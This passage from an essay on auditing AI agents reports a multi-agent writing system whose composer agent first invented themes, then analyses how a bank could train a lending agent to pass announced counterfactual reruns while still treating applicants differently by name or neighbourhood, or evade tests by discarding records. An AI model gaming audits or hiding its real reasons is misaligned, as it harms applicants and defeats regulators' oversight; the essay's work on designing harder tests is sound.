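In one project, the Composer had to write a literature review using only a list of search results. It first invented themes, which the Corroborator rejected. It later submitted a plain list of the papers, which the Critic scored at 28. On the fourth attempt, the Composer refused to invent anything and suggested alternatives, and the Critic gave it 85. Waites writes that nobody had instructed the agent to refuse or individually rewarded it for refusing, but the Critic's scores did favour refusal over the earlier attempts.

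The results show that such a system can run cheaply and that the checker rejects drafts, but not that separating the agents' information caused the improvement, because Waites had no comparison group without that separation. The 52 percent rejection rate also doesn't show that the rejections were correct, although Waites seems to suggest it does when he calls it evidence of genuine quality control. The scores were partly bound to rise, because the system kept revising drafts until the Critic accepted them. All the agents were Claude 4.5 models, people supervised the work throughout, and the system wrote most of the paper reporting these results.

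Even a perfect Corroborator would check only whether a reason is true. It could confirm that an applicant's debts were 45 percent of her income, but the bank would still need reruns to find out whether the agent refused her for that reason.

### When the test becomes another ceremony

Suppose the bank knows that the regulator will rerun 400 files every January with the applicant's religion changed. The bank can train its agent to ignore any mention of religion and publish a clean result each year, while the agent still treats applicants differently because of their names or neighbourhoods. Meyer and Rowan would expect this, since the bank needs the clean result whether or not its reasons are accurate. The other tests can be gamed in similar ways, for example by an agent that delays its answer until the end of its analysis or gives every audience the same story.

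Unannounced sampling makes such preparation harder. After the bank has made its decisions, the regulator can choose real files at random and then choose which facts to change. If an unrecorded factor decides 5 percent of applications, a random sample of 60 files has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of those applications, because 0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.05. Running the original and altered versions of each file 30 times would take 3,600 runs for each factor tested. The bank could evade the test by not keeping its old model or the agent's notes, so the regulator would have to count any case that can't be rerun as a failure.

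Outside testers have less reason than the bank's own staff to avoid bad news, though the difference is smaller if the bank chooses and pays them. Some may be AI agents themselves. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) put nine models in the role of auditor. None gave in significantly when a client asked for a lower estimate, and eight reported the matter to someone more senior when the client hinted at a job. The models differed much more in how they responded to pressure from a partner or colleague in their own firm. An AI tester may therefore be hard for the bank to influence but easier for the tester's own employer, which may want to keep the bank as a client.

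The consequences of a test have to depend on its result, which they did not under New York's hiring law. A bank that fails could be required to reconsider every refusal that cited the same reason, and to stop using the agent until it passes a new test with different factors. But heavier penalties give the bank more reason to hide its records or train the agent for the test, much as the threat of lawsuits skewed bankers' valuations in Delaware. A modest penalty that always follows a failure may work better than a severe one that regulators hesitate to impose.

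The counterfactual test applies to these inspections too. If the bank would have kept the same agent and the same refusals whatever the reruns found, the reruns had no more influence than the scoring sheet the transport office filled in after choosing Arden. The regulator can check what the bank changed after earlier failures.
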